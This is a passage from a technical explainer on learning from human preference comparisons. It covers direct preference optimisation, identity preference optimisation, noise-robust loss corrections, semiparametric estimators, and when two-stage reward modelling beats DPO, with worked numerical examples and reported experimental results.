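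With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method scored 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 65.2% for an ensemble. On pairs in which the worse response was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. A preference for length is the kind of mistake that all the members of an ensemble can share.

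The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with the new reward and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but its averages for the original models do not match their individual scores. The recalculated averages rise from 67.5% to 75.0% for one model and from 62.1% to 62.3% for the other. Two of the eight benchmarks account for 94% of the larger gain.

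Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training. On average, they preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%, and the rest were ties. The comparison did not include a model trained on an ordinary reward, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the new prior.

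## Training directly on preferences without a separate reward model

Two-stage training fits a reward and then moves the language model towards π0 × exp(r/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by solving the target formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π0(y)) + β ln Z.

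Z is expensive to compute because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A over B) = σ(β × h), where h = ln(π*(A) / π0(A)) − ln(π*(B) / π0(B)).

Here h is how much the target raises the log-odds of A against B. In the toy example with β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.97 for A and −0.03 for B, and their difference is the true reward gap of 1.

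DPO puts the model being trained in place of π* and maximises the likelihood of the labels. The quantity β ln(π/π0) then acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every Bradley-Terry reward function can be written this way, up to a constant for each prompt. Training needs no sampling from the model and no reinforcement learning. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research.

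### The noise model acts on the policy

In DPO, the link function converts choice shares directly into response probabilities. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, the logistic link requires βh = 0.85, where h is the change in the log odds of A against B. At β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 4,800. If the developer assumed instead that 10% of answers are random, training on the same 70% share would multiply the odds by about 14,000.

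Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimum even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite and the networks can represent them. A wrong noise model therefore causes the same distortions in DPO as in two-stage training. But a DPO developer has no separate reward to cap, recalibrate or penalise for uncertainty before it affects the policy.

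### Labels that all agree

When every label on a pair favours the same response, the best-fitting reward difference between the two responses is infinite. DPO then pushes βh towards infinity, so the optimal model never gives the rejected response, however large the KL coefficient β is. This means β no longer controls how far the model moves from π0.

Unanimous labels are common in real data. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A 51% of the time, and a comparison with only one label is always unanimous. Training pushes a response that appears in one comparison and loses it towards zero probability. If every response in the dataset appears in exactly one comparison, this happens to half of them.

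In two-stage training, weight penalties and early stopping usually keep the rewards finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model helps keep the trained model close to π0. DPO developers can also stop early, but then the stopping time, rather than β, determines how far the model moves from π0.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with a response's average win rate against a fixed distribution of opponents, which is its Borda count. The target is

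π*(y) ∝ π0(y) × exp(win rate of y / β).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target cannot change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Log-odds are unbounded, and on that scale a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%.

IPO can also learn from labels without a reward model. It treats a win as 1/β and a loss as 0, and fits h to these numbers by least squares. Each comparison enters in both orders, which gives the average of (h − 1/β)² and h². Completing the square turns this into

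(h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

Each label therefore pulls h towards a finite margin of 1/(2β). The margin is 0.5 at β = 1, which multiplies the odds by 1.65, and 5 at β = 0.1, which multiplies them by 148.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three responses, a, b and c, with equal probability under π0. The data had one label per pair, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO put all the probability on a at every β they tried. The optimum of the squared loss gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.00 at β = 0.1. They ran no experiments on language models.

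### What the squared loss still assumes

The squared loss does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but it assumes that the strength of a preference is linear in the share of people who hold it. If a share p of people choose A and the data contain only this pair, the loss gives βh = p − 0.5, so a 70% majority counts as 0.2 and a unanimous one as 0.5.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that each label has the same target margin whether the two responses are nearly equal or far apart in quality. A single label cannot distinguish these cases, so the method uses a reward model to do so. The result of training also depends on which responses people compare, because a response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the formula for the IPO target to study this dependence.

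*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the margin is relative to the reference model. If π0 makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, a perfect fit at β = 1 still leaves the rejected response 61 times as likely. The chosen response becomes the more likely of the two only if β is below 0.11. A developer who trusts π0 would want this, but it may surprise one who expects training to put every labelled pair in the right order.

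A more serious problem is that training can greatly change the probability of responses that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the squared loss controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability close to its value under π0. Suppose people in the toy example compare only A and B, and always choose A. At β = 1, the models (0.26, 0.24, 0.50) and (0.026, 0.024, 0.95) fit equally well, although the second nearly always gives C, which dodges the question. DPO has the same weakness. In reinforcement learning, the second model would sample C often, and the KL penalty would lower its objective.

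### Allowing for flipped labels

Another way to keep the margin finite is to assume that some labels are wrong. Let m = βh be the implicit reward gap in favour of the recorded choice, and let ε be the assumed share of flipped labels. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed for this purpose in 2023, gives the opposite label a weight of ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln σ(−m).

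The slope of this loss is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when

m = ln((1 − ε) / ε).

With ε = 10%, the reward gap stops growing at ln 9, or about 2.2. This caps h at 2.2/β, so at β = 0.1 the odds can still grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, compared with 148 for the squared loss. With smoothing, β again limits how far the policy can move from the reference, but small values of β still produce extreme policies.

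Smoothing also shrinks gaps that label noise has already made too small. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a true gap of 2.20, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. The recorded share for A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so ordinary DPO fits a gap of 1.52. Smoothing moves the target share closer to one half, to 75.6%, which reduces the fitted gap to 1.13.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reverse the sign of the second term and rescale:

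loss = [−(1 − ε) ln σ(m) + ε ln σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If a label is correct with probability 1 − ε, the terms for the wrong label cancel on average. The term for the correct label has coefficient (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves exactly the loss on clean labels. In the example, the fitted gap returns to 2.20.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise the exact negative log-likelihood of the flipped labels, −ln[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], because its average differs from the clean loss. But with unlimited data and the right ε, it also gives 2.20. At ε = 5%, it corresponds to the noise model that Christiano and colleagues used, in which 10% of answers are random.

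The unbiased loss does not solve the problem of unanimous labels. Ordinary DPO pushes the gap m upwards with strength σ(−m), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. Smoothing subtracts ε from this strength, while the unbiased loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%. The push therefore never shrinks to zero, and m grows faster on a unanimous pair than under ordinary DPO. The paper's guarantee avoids this by assuming that the network's parameters are bounded. Under that and other conditions, reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

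### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The theory treats the flip rate as known, but in practice developers have to tune it. The table shows the fitted gap in the same example, where the true gap is 2.20 and the true flip rate is 10%.

| Assumed flip rate | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.96 | 3.11 |
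| 20% | 0.81 | infinite |

If the assumed noise rate is too low, the correction leaves some of the bias in place. Overestimating the rate can be much worse. Since 18% of the recorded labels favour B, the correction treats all of them as mistakes once the assumed rate reaches 18%, and the gap between A and B becomes infinite. With smoothing, an overestimate only weakens the model's preference for A.

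Developers could easily overestimate the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies found noise levels of 20 to 40% in preference data, but it counts both ambiguous and incorrect preferences as noise. If people split 70/30 on a pair, 30% of the labels go against the majority even with no flips. A developer who enters 30% as the flip rate then gets an infinite gap between the two responses. A single rate is also a crude description of label noise, which *RE-PO* attributes to errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and low-effort or adversarial answers.

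Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the average true reward after training.

| Method | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

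DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99, and the squared loss on noisy labels scored 0.82. The setting favours the correction because every label marked the better response as preferred before the flips, so a larger gap always helped, and because the test did not penalise distance from π0. If we pool similar pairs, the gap that minimises the loss with 40% of labels flipped is 0.41 for ordinary DPO, 0.08 with smoothing and infinite with the correction.

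On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown, an assumed rate of 10% worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as the judge, the correction improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. The paper gives no error bars for these figures.

### Learning without a known link function

The corrections above still assume that clean choices follow a logistic curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the choice probability is some increasing function of the reward difference, and that this function is the same for every pair.

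Comparisons then cannot determine the scale of the reward, so instead of fixing β, Kallus maximizes the average reward while keeping the average KL from π0 to at most κ. The best policy still has the form π0 × exp(r/β), but β is now whatever value makes the average KL equal κ. With κ = 0.32 in the toy example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 require β = 1, and rewards of 20, 10 and 0 require β = 10. Both give the target (0.53, 0.29, 0.18).

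The probability that people choose A over B now depends on the policy only through an unknown curve applied to h. Econometricians call this a single-index model. The target requires the relative sizes of the differences, but the unknown curve can absorb any increasing transformation of h, and such a transformation can change those sizes.

Kallus's identification condition requires that two policies whose values of h differ only by an increasing transformation imply the same rewards, apart from scale and a constant for each prompt. This holds when there are at least three responses and the comparisons cover enough combinations of large and small gaps, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C. Suppose the true gaps are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 2 from A to C. A transformation that leaves 1 unchanged but turns 2 into 4 keeps the gaps in order, but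 no set of rewards has gaps of 1, 1 and 4. With enough such triples, only a change of scale keeps all the gaps consistent.

The argument assumes that every prompt has the same curve, so the method cannot correct for noise that varies between prompts. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption that lets the curve vary, but it is generally enough to identify only which response is better.

Kallus proposes three estimators:

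- The profiled estimator finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. It converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves no rate, and small changes in the policy can change the loss abruptly.
- The orthogonalised estimator averages the labels of comparisons with similar values of h to estimate the curve. Small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. Since the estimated curve may slope downwards, the method can learn the reward backwards, so it needs a final check that h rises with people's choices.
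- The ranking estimator compares pairs of comparisons. It favours policies that give a higher h to comparisons the first response won than to comparisons it lost, and needs no estimate of the curve.

The ranking estimator is simpler than the orthogonalised estimator, but its error bound shrinks more slowly. For one fairly complex class of policies, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/12) rather than n^(−1/4), so halving it would take about 4,000 times as much data instead of 16 times. The version that Kallus trains also replaces the exact ranking objective with a logistic loss on the sum of two comparisons' margins, which reintroduces assumptions about the curve.

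Kallus ran simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, first using a logistic curve and then splitting it into two curves shifted in opposite directions. At the largest shift, the better response wins 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. All the methods did well with the logistic curve. As the shift grew, DPO and the ranking method got worse, though small shifts affected the ranking method somewhat less. The profiled method stayed roughly level but did less well overall, and the orthogonalised method was consistently best.

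Kallus also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model on 5,000 simulated comparisons, with a reward model's scores as the true reward. DPO again performed worse as the curve moved away from the logistic, and the new methods declined less. But the order of the new methods changed. The ranking method was now the most stable, while the other two gave noisy results. Because the experiment had only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

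### When two stages do better than one

Things other than the link function can also be wrong. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and study what happens when the networks cannot represent the right answer. The table gives their results for unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

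| What the networks can represent | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Equal |
| The true reward but not the best policy | Two-stage training, or equal |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO, or equal |
| Neither, with the same limits on both | Equal |
| Neither, with one more flexible than the other | Either |

When only the policy is limited, two-stage training learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, and that policy may earn less reward. Collecting new comparisons on the current model's responses does not close this gap. When the policy and the reward model have the same limits, new comparisons can make DPO better than two-stage training.

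With limited data, reward modelling and DPO can differ in accuracy even if both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features of the first token affect its reward. A reward model can be fitted by selecting those few features. But a policy generates the first token before the second, so its implicit reward must also account for how π0 is likely to continue, which can involve all d features. After n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of order √(k ln d / n), while DPO's is at least of order d/n.

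Ignoring constants, the reward model has the better of these bounds only when n is below d²/(k ln d), which is about 14,000 when 10 of 1,000 features are relevant. A slower method that searches for the best k features has a smaller error bound, k ln d / n, which removes this limit on n.

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the theory when only the policy or only the reward model was limited. In another test, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and overall quality, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. Shi and colleagues think that real rewards are often simpler than the policies they imply, and that this is one reason two-stage training has often beaten DPO in practice.
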